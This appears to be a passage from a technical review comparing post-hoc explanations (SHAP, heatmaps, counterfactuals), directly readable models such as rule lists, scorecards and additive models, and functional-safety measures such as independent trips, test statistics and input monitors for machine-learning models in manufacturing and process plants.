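Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, applied heatmap methods to photographs of castings and metal surfaces, and SHAP to recordings of machine noise. They report that the explanations matched physical defects and faults. They did not test the explanations with workers, though other researchers have tested heatmaps with inspectors at a Siemens factory.

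Heatmaps can also work on time series. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) recommends a one-dimensional Grad-CAM to show when the evidence for a prediction appeared in a signal, alongside SHAP to show which sensors mattered. The review also cautions that nobody has yet established how accurate the fast versions of these methods are, or how they affect operators' confidence.

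### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the idea for decisions such as loans. An applicant who earns £30,000 might learn that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. The lender doesn't have to disclose how its model works, which makes the method attractive to vendors with trade secrets. Similarly, a supplier that lost a contract over nine late deliveries might learn that it would have kept the contract with four.

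The software looks for the inputs x′ closest to the actual inputs x for which the model h gives a different answer:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

Suppose the pump alarm sounds when the risk reaches 0.50. With both readings high the risk is 0.70, and there are two simple counterfactuals.

- If vibration had been normal and temperature still high, the risk would have been 0.20 and the alarm would not have sounded.
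- If temperature had been normal and vibration still high, the risk would have been 0.30 and the alarm would not have sounded.

The closest counterfactual depends on how the software weighs a change in mm/s against a change in degrees. Wachter and colleagues think showing several counterfactuals is often more informative than showing only the closest.

Both explanations describe how the model's output depends on the sensor readings, which are only symptoms of what is happening in the pump, so neither is a repair instruction. If a worn bearing is causing both the heat and the vibration, cooling the casing until the temperature looks normal would lower the predicted risk to 0.30 and stop the alarm, but the bearing would keep wearing out.

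The counterfactuals also assume that one reading can change while the other stays the same, but slowing the pump might lower both readings and the flow. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a farming team told to move its rice paddy to higher ground for a better yield. Moving uphill also lowers the temperature, by perhaps 1°C for every 100 m, so the predicted yield may not improve. The paper proves that acting on a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if none of the model's other inputs depend on the ones a person changes.

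Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the easiest action that would change the outcome, taking its knock-on effects into account. This requires a cause-and-effect model of the process, which many plants would struggle to supply because their engineering data are out of date. That was partly why they bought a machine-learning model.

Counterfactuals work well for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. In an image, the smallest change that alters the model's decision may be scattered pixels that mean nothing to an inspector. Finding a counterfactual can take many runs of the model, and engineers have to rule out changes that nobody can make, such as cooler weather.

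### Finding faulty machines in a chip factory

The best field evidence for post-hoc explanations comes from a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland, that makes high-power semiconductors. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) investigated why some batches of transistor chips had so many rejects. Each batch goes through 200 process steps, and the factory tests the chips only at the end. The researchers had data on 3,614 production parameters for each of 1,197 batches. To protect the company's figures, they reported yield on a scale from 0 for the worst batch to 100 for the best, with an average of 82.1.

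They trained a model made of many decision trees to predict a batch's yield and computed SHAP scores for every parameter in every training batch, which took about a second on an office computer. To rank the process steps, they averaged the absolute values of each parameter's scores and added up the averages within each step. The total was negligible for 159 of the 200 steps. They selected step 25, which implants impurities into the silicon and had the highest total (4.18), and step 166, an etching step with a total of 2.30.

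Engineers could not adjust the parameters in these steps directly, because these were measurements, not settings. But the engineers suggested that the readings might depend on which machine was used. The researchers averaged the SHAP scores by machine and found large differences. In step 25, one machine had an average score of +2.40, while the other two had −13.40 and −11.42. One of the four etching machines in step 166 also stood out, with an average of +1.57. The proposed change was therefore to send wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, through the better machine at each step.

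Hitachi ABB tested this on a new batch of 24 wafers, split into four groups of six. The wafers' processing differed only in the machines used for the two steps.

| Machine in step 25 | Machine in step 166 | Yield score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | 38.2 |
| Recommended | Lowest-scoring | 50.6 |
| Lowest-scoring | Recommended | 85.7 |
| Recommended | Recommended | 86.0 |

The 47.8-point gain between the first and last groups overstates the benefit, because the factory did not normally send everything through the worst machines. The last group was only 3.9 points above the historical average. According to the company, that amounted to a 21.7% reduction in yield loss.

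Company experts then suggested that the bad implantation machines shed particles onto the wafers and that one type of etching machine scratched them during loading. Almost all the gain came from the etching step, although the SHAP ranking had put implantation first. The ranking reflected how often the factory had used the bad machines as well as how much damage they did.

Hitachi ABB later used the method on a different chip, where it identified two etching steps that the company's usual quality tools had missed. Yield loss fell by 51.3% between February–June and July–August 2020, but there was no control group, so something else may have contributed.

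The wafer experiment shows that the choice of machine mattered, and the results of other methods the researchers tried on the same data suggest that SHAP was needed to find this out. A linear method found one parameter in step 25 and nothing in step 166. Its average error in predicting yield was 7.5 points, against 6.2 for the black-box model. A decision tree had an error of 6.7 points, which was not statistically significantly different from the black box's, but its branches did not indicate that the worst etching machine was a problem. In this case, the black box with explanations was more useful than a readable model of similar accuracy.

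Senoner and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their approach. SHAP scores reflect correlations, so engineers had to propose plausible causes and the factory had to run an experiment. They also note that other researchers have shown that people can deliberately fool post-hoc methods. The approach also can't detect a problem that never varies. If an oven has always run at the wrong temperature, the data contain no better batches to compare. The engineers who used these explanations had time for an experiment, but a control-room operator may have only minutes.

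### Turning scores into something an operator can use

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built with the equipment maker Weir for machines that crush ore between two rolls. An optimiser recommends a pressure and a roll speed, and the software explains why these settings differ from the previous recommendation.

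In one example, with figures altered for confidentiality, the recommended pressure fell from 125 to 122 bar. SHAP attributed a drop of about 3.5 bar to a new target that allowed a slightly coarser product, and a rise of about 0.5 bar to coarser incoming ore. A language model then turned the scores into a few sentences of plain English, which adds another step where errors can occur.

The general-purpose version of SHAP was slow, taking 363 seconds with 1,000 samples, because it had to solve the optimisation again for every combination it sampled. (Darm and colleagues mention a LIME-like method for supply-chain schedules that also has to solve the whole problem repeatedly.) Calculating directly how the best settings shift when an input changes slightly cut the time to about eight seconds and gave almost identical scores. This shortcut works only while the best settings stay clear of the machine's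 operating limits, so it would fail when the best result would require more pressure than the machine allows.

Two process engineers and an expert on the machine gave informal feedback. They found the explanations accurate and helpful, but skipped the detailed breakdown and looked for the recommendation. One, who had no background in SHAP, could not follow the section on what the values meant. The team removed the raw scores, put a one-sentence summary first and rounded the numbers, so that "166.8 bar" became "165 bar". It has not yet run a formal study with users.

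A common complaint about post-hoc explanations is that they answer a data scientist's question rather than an operator's. Pereira and colleagues' survey cites a fatigue-monitoring system by Mohapatra and colleagues, who used SHAP to identify chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. The system's dashboard shows a fatigue score but doesn't help a scheduler decide whose shift to change. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap when engineers hand over a ranked list of variables. The recipients want to know what would happen if they changed something, which such a list cannot show. Siemens likewise concluded that explanations need translating for each role, and that this makes them hard to extend across a company.

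Supporters can reply that these are faults of presentation, and that Darm and colleagues fixed several of them after talking to three people. That reply is fair for wording and units, but it doesn't answer the question about causes, because attributions show what influenced the model, not what would happen in the plant.

For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić (2026) interviewed four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon for about 15 minutes each. All four considered explanations essential and wanted to know where to look when something went wrong, but AI was barely part of their daily work. One would want more than an explanation before relying on AI, and would first run it alongside existing procedures and compare the results.

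A study of Scania trucks shows why a model's track record matters even when its predictions are explained. Dimidov and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, used SHAP to explain individual predictions about a truck component. Their model sorted trucks into five classes of urgency. In the test, it correctly put 51 of the 60 most urgent cases in the most urgent class, but it also put 2,928 of the 4,903 least urgent cases there. Those false alarms may be worth accepting if breakdowns are expensive enough. A technician could see which readings led to each of the 3,052 most urgent warnings, but the explanation of a false alarm would look much like the explanation of a real one.

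## The case for models that people can read directly

Advocates of readable models want to use models that people can follow, such as a list of rules that fits on one page, so that no post-hoc explanation is needed. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Most of her examples are from criminal justice and medicine, but she came to the subject partly through predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid.

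### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first premise is that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If a simple explanation always matched the black box's outputs, a plant could discard the black box and predict with the explanation, which people can read. An explanation too simple to replace the black box must therefore sometimes differ from its outputs.

This reasoning applies to LIME, which builds a simple model that makes its own predictions. It applies less well to SHAP, whose scores add up exactly to the output they explain. SHAP scores omit information, such as how the inputs interact, but they do not contradict the model. Rudin treats omissions as a separate fault. In one of her examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for the same photograph of a dog.

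An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different inputs. For example, a pump model might use motor current, which usually rises with temperature. A simple rule about temperature might then reproduce nearly all of the model's warnings, and a technician following that rule might check the cooling even though the model does not use temperature.

The second premise is that such errors are unacceptable in high-stakes work. If nine explanations in ten are right, an operator who receives 45 warnings, as in the Qatari pump test, will see four or five wrong explanations and won't know which they are. Engineers looking for a fault have two models to check instead of one. A black box also makes it hard to allow for facts outside the data. COMPAS, a secret risk score used in US courts, left out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not have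 known. The planner who could not tell whether her forecast included the promotion had the same problem.

But a plant might sensibly accept some wrong explanations if a black box catches failures that every readable model misses. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that a readable model is often just as accurate. Rudin makes this claim mainly for tables whose columns mean something to people. In the New York project, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them brought significant improvements.

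### Rule lists and scorecards

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. CORELS, a program Rudin describes, searches for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On records from Florida, it produced three rules that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

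A scorecard adds up points instead. Another program, RiskSLIM, chooses a few conditions and gives each a whole number of points, so that the total predicts the outcome as well as possible. The scorecard below is an example with invented conditions and figures.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Vibration above 3.0 mm/s | +2 |
| Temperature up by more than 3°C in the past hour | +1 |
| Motor current more than 10% above normal | +1 |
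| Bearing replaced in the past 90 days | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bearing failure this week | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

The risks follow the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − total)), but the technician only needs the table. Her pump vibrates at 3.4 mm/s, its temperature has risen by 4°C in an hour, its current is normal, and it got a new bearing six weeks ago. That makes 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 2 points, or a risk of 26.9%. Suppose opening the pump costs $1,000, and a breakdown costs $10,000 more than a planned repair. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.269 × $10,000 = $2,690, so she should open it.

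She also knows that a contractor knocked the vibration sensor that morning. Without the two points from that sensor, the total is 0, the risk is 4.7% and the expected cost of waiting is $470. The decision depends on one doubtful reading, which she can check with a handheld meter before she stops the pump.

Scorecards exaggerate small differences near a cutoff, so a pump at 3.1 mm/s gets two more points than a nearly identical pump at 2.9. Like counterfactual explanations, the points also describe symptoms rather than causes.

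### Additive models

An additive model replaces those jumps with a curve for each input. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it calculates

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve that turns one reading into a score. The operator finds the current vibration on its curve, reads off the score, does the same for the other inputs and adds all the scores to β₀. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, builds the curves from many small decision trees. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out, the reasons it gives for each prediction are exact. On screen they might look just like a SHAP chart, but each bar shows a score that the model added up to make the prediction.

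Engineers can also inspect a whole curve before anyone relies on it. If the predicted risk falls at very high vibration, for example, that may be because operators always shut such pumps down before they failed.

However, separate curves for each input miss the combined effects of inputs. In the earlier SHAP example, the risk was 0.70 when vibration and temperature were both high. Curves that match the example's other three figures give a risk of only 0.49 in that case, just below the alarm level of 0.50. Adding a term for the pair corrects the error, and the operator can read that term from a heat map with one input on each axis.

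These curves and maps can be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that methods such as the explainable boosting machine produce contours too irregular to check against what people know of the process. Koike's alternative allows only one smooth hill or valley per pair of inputs.

### Influence diagrams and physical equations

A Bayesian network is a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Each box stands for something uncertain, such as a valve fault or the pressure in a tank. Each box also has a table with the probability of each of its values, given the values of the boxes that point to it. An influence diagram adds boxes for decisions and costs. An engineer can follow the arrows from a failed valve to low flow to falling pressure.

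In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind for a simulated formaldehyde plant. (Two of them worked for the company that makes the influence-diagram software they used.) In one scenario, a tank's automatic pressure control fails, so too little nitrogen flows in and the pressure drops.

The system first looks for readings that do not belong together. For readings e₁ to eₙ, it calculates

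conflict = log [ P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) ÷ P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

A result above zero means the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose the control is in automatic mode 95% of the time, the flow is low 4% of the time, and both are true 0.1% of the time. The conflict is log(0.95 × 0.04 ÷ 0.001), or about 3.6. A control-valve failure would make low flow in automatic mode unsurprising. The conflict disappears when the system assumes this failure, so the system reports it as the fault.

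Next, the system forecasts the tank's condition in ten one-minute steps. The pressure table comes from the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure from the amount of gas and the space it fills. For each available setting, the system multiplies the probability of each consequence by its cost, with a tank explosion priced at about $1 million. It then recommends the setting with the lowest expected cost. In this scenario, it recommends that the operator switch off automatic control and set the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 m³/h.

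The diagram gives a range because it works in intervals, and much narrower intervals would make its tables too large to calculate in a practical time. A reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network that learned by trial and error to keep the process near its targets, gives an exact figure, 5.6 m³/h. The system shows that figure only if it lies within the diagram's range, and otherwise shows the range alone. Nobody can tell from the network why it gave 5.6 rather than 4.5, but the recommendation always stays within limits that engineers can check.

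The diagnosis can also change as evidence arrives. In another scenario, the system first attributes low flow to the control valve. When the flow is still low ten seconds later, it attributes the problem to the main nitrogen supply instead and recommends switching to the backup. The backup takes two minutes to start, so the system also recommends reducing the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure.

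The design has limits. Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged it infeasible to diagram the whole process for their third scenario, so they modelled only the parts that scenario needed. Where they had no physical equation, they filled in the tables by judgement, and they say these values need revising. The operator sees the fault, its possible consequences and the recommended steps, but not the diagram, so mainly engineers can read the model. Participants who used it generally reacted faster but understood the plant's state less well.

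Engineers can also start from a physical equation and let machine learning supply only a correction:

prediction = physical equation + learned correction

Suppose the equation gives a motor current of 40 A for the present flow and pressure, and the correction adds 2 A for wear that the equation ignores. If the meter shows 49 A, the operator can see that 7 A is unexplained. The correction may be a black box, but engineers can cap its size, much as the influence diagram confines the learning agent. This approach needs equations that still describe the equipment, so outdated engineering data can rule it out.

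### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Recent tests on tabular data do not support a general claim that readable models are as accurate as black boxes. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. At their best settings, the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 1292, and LightGBM, a black box made of many decision trees, scored 1532. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a 400-point lead corresponds to winning 91% of comparisons, so LightGBM's 240-point lead corresponds to winning about 80%.

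A method can win often but by small margins. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 8.3% lower than LightGBM's, 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 30.6% lower than a simple linear model's. Fitting curves instead of straight lines therefore closes much of the gap between the linear model and the best method. But black boxes have improved since. *TabAbax* (2026) later ranked 99 methods, and the leading model, Kumo-Tabular, won 94.6% of its comparisons.

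Rudin could fairly reply that these tests use fixed datasets, so nobody gets to read the model, find a mistake in the data and try again. She has also narrowed her claim. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), she says that simple models perform as well as complex ones on noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. If two pumps have identical readings and only one fails, no model can get both right, however complex it is. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that noise leaves many models about equally good, and that a large set of good models is more likely to include a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), also by Rudin and colleagues, goes further, saying that black boxes have no performance advantage over readable models, which does not fit the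 TabArena results as a general statement.

In Koike's tests, the benefit of a more complex model depended on the problem. On health-survey data about diabetes, an explainable boosting machine with pair terms barely beat a linear model, scoring 0.831 against 0.825. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it. In predicting bicycle rentals, where the inputs interact strongly, the typical error fell from 142 with the linear model to 100 with separate curves and 49 with pair terms. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly finds that additive models stay competitive on small tables but lose accuracy where combinations of many inputs dominate.

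A black box can still be the better choice when a readable model is only slightly less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 on the same ranking measure and an additive model scored 0.900. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations performs well in this case, because it keeps the extra accuracy and its explanations lose little of what the readable model would have shown.

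A plant can't reliably pick the best readable model in advance, at least for yes-or-no predictions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. A plant would have to try several methods, and those that do the most to keep a model small take much longer to train.

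Raw time series are harder to make readable than tables, but some methods explain a signal by its resemblance to short, typical patterns. For example, an operator could see that a crimping press's force curve contains the dip that usually means missing wire strands. *ProtoTSNet* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to ROCKET, a leading black-box method, on a standard collection of multi-sensor datasets. *INSHAPE* (2026) needed only about 2.4 patterns per case on 128 single-signal datasets, but it was compared only with other pattern-based methods, so the results do not show how its accuracy compares with that of black-box models.

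Images are the hardest case for readable models. Rudin's colleagues built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, and she reported in 2018 that these were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. By 2025 she wrote that enormously complex networks dominated computer vision, where the right answer seldom depends on chance. Inspecting castings by camera is therefore a weaker candidate for a readable model than forecasting pump failures.

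None of these datasets shows how much accuracy, if any, a plant would lose by using a readable model on its own machines. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A buyer could put that requirement in the contract without waiting for a law.

### Long rule lists and opaque inputs

Critics point out that a list of 200 rules is too long to be readable in practice. Rudin agrees, and says that older methods might use 200 conditions where five could be as accurate. CORELS penalizes longer lists to prevent this. Finding the best short list is computationally hard, but CORELS did it in under a minute for the Florida data.

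If a problem really needs 200 rules, their arrangement affects how easily a technician can follow a decision. In an ordered list, she can understand why rule 150 applied only if she knows that the previous 149 did not. A decision tree with 256 end points can reach any of them in eight tests, so she can follow a single case (a good local explanation) even though the whole tree is too large to keep in her head (a poor global one).

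A more serious objection is that readable inputs may come from an opaque model. A scorecard might give three points for "crack visible", but a neural network has to detect cracks. In concept bottleneck models, for example, a network scores an image for concepts that people recognise, and a simpler model turns those scores into a decision.

The concept names can be almost meaningless. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that some of these models classified everyday images with over 85% accuracy when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Both steps were linear, so they combined into one calculation that bypassed the concepts. Tapli and colleagues prevent this by adding a non-linear step.

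Concepts with sensible names can also be unreliable. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied models that identify 200 species of bird from concepts such as "curved beak". People had marked which concepts they saw in each photograph, and those marks alone identified the species only about 37% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Errors in the marks may account for part of the gap, but much of the extra accuracy came from elsewhere in the image. In one common design, covering the part of the bird that a concept describes barely changed that concept's score.

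This objection hardly applies to a scorecard whose inputs come from a thermometer and a vibration meter. With a camera system, an inspector can at least look at the casting and correct a false "crack", but the correction may not have the effect she intends. If the crack score responds to a stain that often appears beside cracks, the rest of the model has learned to use that score as a sign of the stain. Engineers can test for this before installation by covering the cracks in sample photographs and checking whether the crack score falls.

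## The case for testing and independent protection instead of explanations

An engineer can test the model by covering the cracks in sample photographs and watching how the crack score changes. She learns how the model behaves without following its calculation. Many safety engineers and some philosophers think such evidence is the right basis for trusting a model. They would measure how often it fails and add limits that hold regardless of its output.

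### Reliability without reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. The philosopher Alex London uses examples like this to defend black-box AI in medicine (*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, 2019). He argues that when people know little about the causes at work, a careful trial showing that a treatment works is worth more than a plausible account of why it should.

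The argument applies less well to a factory. Engineers usually know more about why a pump overheats than doctors knew about how aspirin works, so they can often give a physical reason and check it. Testing is also harder, because a plant may have only one pump of a given type, while a drug trial can enrol thousands of patients. But engineers at a plant with outdated engineering data are closer to the doctors' position.

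In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan objects to the demand for interpretability, arguing that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She says people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they should pursue those goals directly. She also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary with the same title, quotes her comparison to a person who is asked why she gave an answer and responds by describing how her neurons are firing.

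Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Considering the goal also does not always weaken the case for explanations. A plant that needs to stop a reactor from overheating can do so directly with a temperature limit, but a technician who needs to know which part of a machine to open needs a reason, which testing cannot supply. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can improve people's working understanding of a black box.

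### Functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm. Suppose a learned model controls the heating of a chemical reactor that could burst above 200°C, and a separate device, called a trip, cuts the heating at 185°C. Cutting the heating is a safety function. Each time the temperature reaches 185°C, there is a demand on the trip, and its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it then fails to cut the heating.

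Engineers can estimate this probability from how often the parts break and how often someone checks them. If the trip's switch jams once in 50 years on average and a technician tests it every year, a jammed switch goes unnoticed for about six months. The trip is therefore out of action for half a year in every 50, which gives a probability of 0.01. In general,

probability of failure on demand ≈ ½ × failures per year × years between tests

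Testing the switch only every four years would raise the probability to 0.04.

IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that seldom have to act, SIL 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so the range for SIL 4 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. For functions that work continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour.

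A SIL also determines how carefully engineers must design and check the equipment, because failure statistics for switches do not cover mistakes in software. Software does not wear out, and a fault recurs whenever the same conditions do. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that conventional standards address these mistakes by keeping designs simple and predictable. A learned model is neither simple nor predictable, and its mistakes may come from its training data as well as its code.

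### Why the trip is separate

Engineers give the 185°C cut-off its own thermometer, logic and switch. Programming the cut-off into the computer that runs the model and using one thermometer for both would save money. But if that thermometer read 20 degrees too low, the model would overheat the reactor and the cut-off would come too late.

The benefit is easy to calculate if the two fail independently:

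accidents per year = dangerous model errors per year × probability that the trip fails

If there is one dangerous error a year and the trip fails once in 100 demands, there will be 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century.

This figure gets much worse if the protection shares a weakness with the system it guards. Suppose 5% of the dangerous errors come from a fault that also disables the trip. The rate becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 accidents a year, or about one every 17 years. A company can also disable the protection. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts that Uber had disabled the carmaker's automatic braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

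The model's quality matters even with a fully independent trip. IET warns that an AI system may increase the number of demands on a safety system. If the reactor model learned that running hotter raises output, it might cause five demands a year instead of one. The same trip would then allow an accident every 20 years.

### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a model has passed n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

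(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a plant therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free trials. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total.

| Failure rate to rule out | Safety integrity level | Failure-free trials | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | SIL 1 | 30 | 1 month |
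| 1 in 100 or more | SIL 2 | 300 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | SIL 3 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | SIL 4 | 30,000 | 82 years |

These figures cover only the numerical part of each level, and a plant with a clean record would still have to meet the design requirements. They also show that a small test proves little. The Qatari pump model's test, for example, contained 39 early-warning cases. Even if the model had caught all of them, it might still have missed as many as one in 13 in the long run.

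A strong argument for independent protection is that it makes the safety target feasible to test. Suppose the plant wants to show that the reactor will have less than one accident a century. Without a trip, every dangerous model error could become an accident, so the plant would need to run for about 300 years without such an error, which nobody can do. With a trip that fails no more than once in 100 demands, the plant needs to show only that the model makes less than one dangerous error a year. That takes about three years without such an error, plus about 300 tests of the trip without a failure to support the 1-in-100 figure.

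The trials have to be separate and representative, though. A pump that logs a reading every minute produces 3,000 readings in 50 hours, but if it ran steadily throughout, those readings amount to little more than one trial.

Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, notes that engineers often cannot patch one component of a learned model and may have to retrain it on new data. The retrained model may behave differently anywhere, so a cautious engineer would start counting again from zero. Belliardi, who is secretary of the IEC's committee on industrial automation, describes the testing of such systems as still at an early stage. Ladkin adds that experts still disagree about whether statistical testing is acceptable at all for evaluating safety-related software.

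### Sorting AI by its role in safety

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report with guidance on AI in functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. The report sorts AI by its role in a safety function and by how well engineers can assure it. The examples in this table are illustrative.

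| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make decisions automatically | A camera model that stops a robot when someone comes near |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automatic decisions | A model that checks the trip's sensor for faults |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that can make decisions automatically | A tool that writes code for the trip |
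| B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that makes no automatic decisions | A tool that writes code for the trip's fault display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A reactor controller that changes how often the trip must act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have isolated it | A maintenance forecast that can read plant data but change nothing |

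The other scale has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the guidance came out.

At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional measures, and no accepted method exists for Class III. At level D, the existing approach to reducing risk applies to all three classes. A neural network that nobody can verify may therefore be unacceptable as the reactor's trip but acceptable as an isolated advisory tool. Only level D allows a model that keeps learning during operation.

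This scheme also partly supports the case for readable models. TR 5469 suggests treating a simple formula as Class I if engineers set its numbers by hand. A learned model can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify what it learned. Complex neural networks usually fall into Class II or III.

The guidance gives less weight to post-hoc explanations. It accepts that heatmaps can help engineers check a model or investigate an incident. But it warns that an explanation drawn from some layers of a network cannot alone justify a claim of safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers may undermine it.

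TR 5469 contains advice but no requirements. Ladkin also doubts that its account of AI covers every industrial use. He reads it as describing AI as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults, for example to get a prediction. That does not fit an adaptive controller, which sends commands to equipment and may change itself in response to what happens. NASA has flown aircraft with neural networks as adaptive controllers since the 1990s.

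ISO and IEC are turning the advice into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page for the first part, states that companies should use that part with existing functional-safety standards. The comment period for a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. In late May, Belliardi listed all three parts and a new edition of IEC 61508 as still in progress.

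The current edition gives little guidance in the meantime. According to *AI at work* (2021), it neither recommends nor advises against using AI to correct errors at SIL 1, the lowest level. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes that if he had to defend using AI for safety today, people would ask why he took the risk. But one day, he writes, they may ask why he failed to use AI that would have prevented an accident.

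### Operating limits

IET argues that because people find it hard to understand why an AI system behaves as it does, engineers need a mechanism that keeps its output within safe bounds. In many cases this will be a layer of fixed rules that overrides the model.

The simplest rule caps a setting, such as the reactor's heating power. But equipment does not respond instantly. If the reactor climbs another 12 degrees after the heating stops, a cut-off at 185°C allows a peak of 197°C, while a cut-off at 190°C would be too late because the peak would reach 202°C. A faster rise might call for an earlier cut-off, so engineers may have to base the limit on how fast the temperature is rising. They also need to ensure that the plant can still reach a safe state from any condition the model has put it in.

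Limits can also be too tight. If engineers let the model vary the heating by only 1%, it could do little harm, but it would also be almost useless. TR 5469 cautions that a simple cap may largely determine the model's behaviour, in which case the plant gains little from using AI.

### Monitors and stated uncertainty

Models are least reliable on inputs unlike their training data, so a plant can run a monitor that looks for unfamiliar readings. Checking each reading separately misses strange combinations. Take two pump readings, flow and motor current, that normally rise and fall together with a correlation ρ of 0.9. If x₁ and x₂ are their distances from average in standard deviations, a standard measure of unfamiliarity is

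d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

When flow and current are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, d² is about 2.4, which is unremarkable. When flow is 1.5 above and current is 1.5 below, each reading still looks ordinary by itself, but d² is 45. For readings that follow a bell curve, only 1% of normal cases exceed about 9.2, so a monitor set at that level would raise an alarm in the second case.

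Photographs are harder because they contain thousands of pixels, and small changes that look like random noise can make a deep network misclassify an image. Engineers can also monitor the output, for instance by comparing it with a physical estimate.

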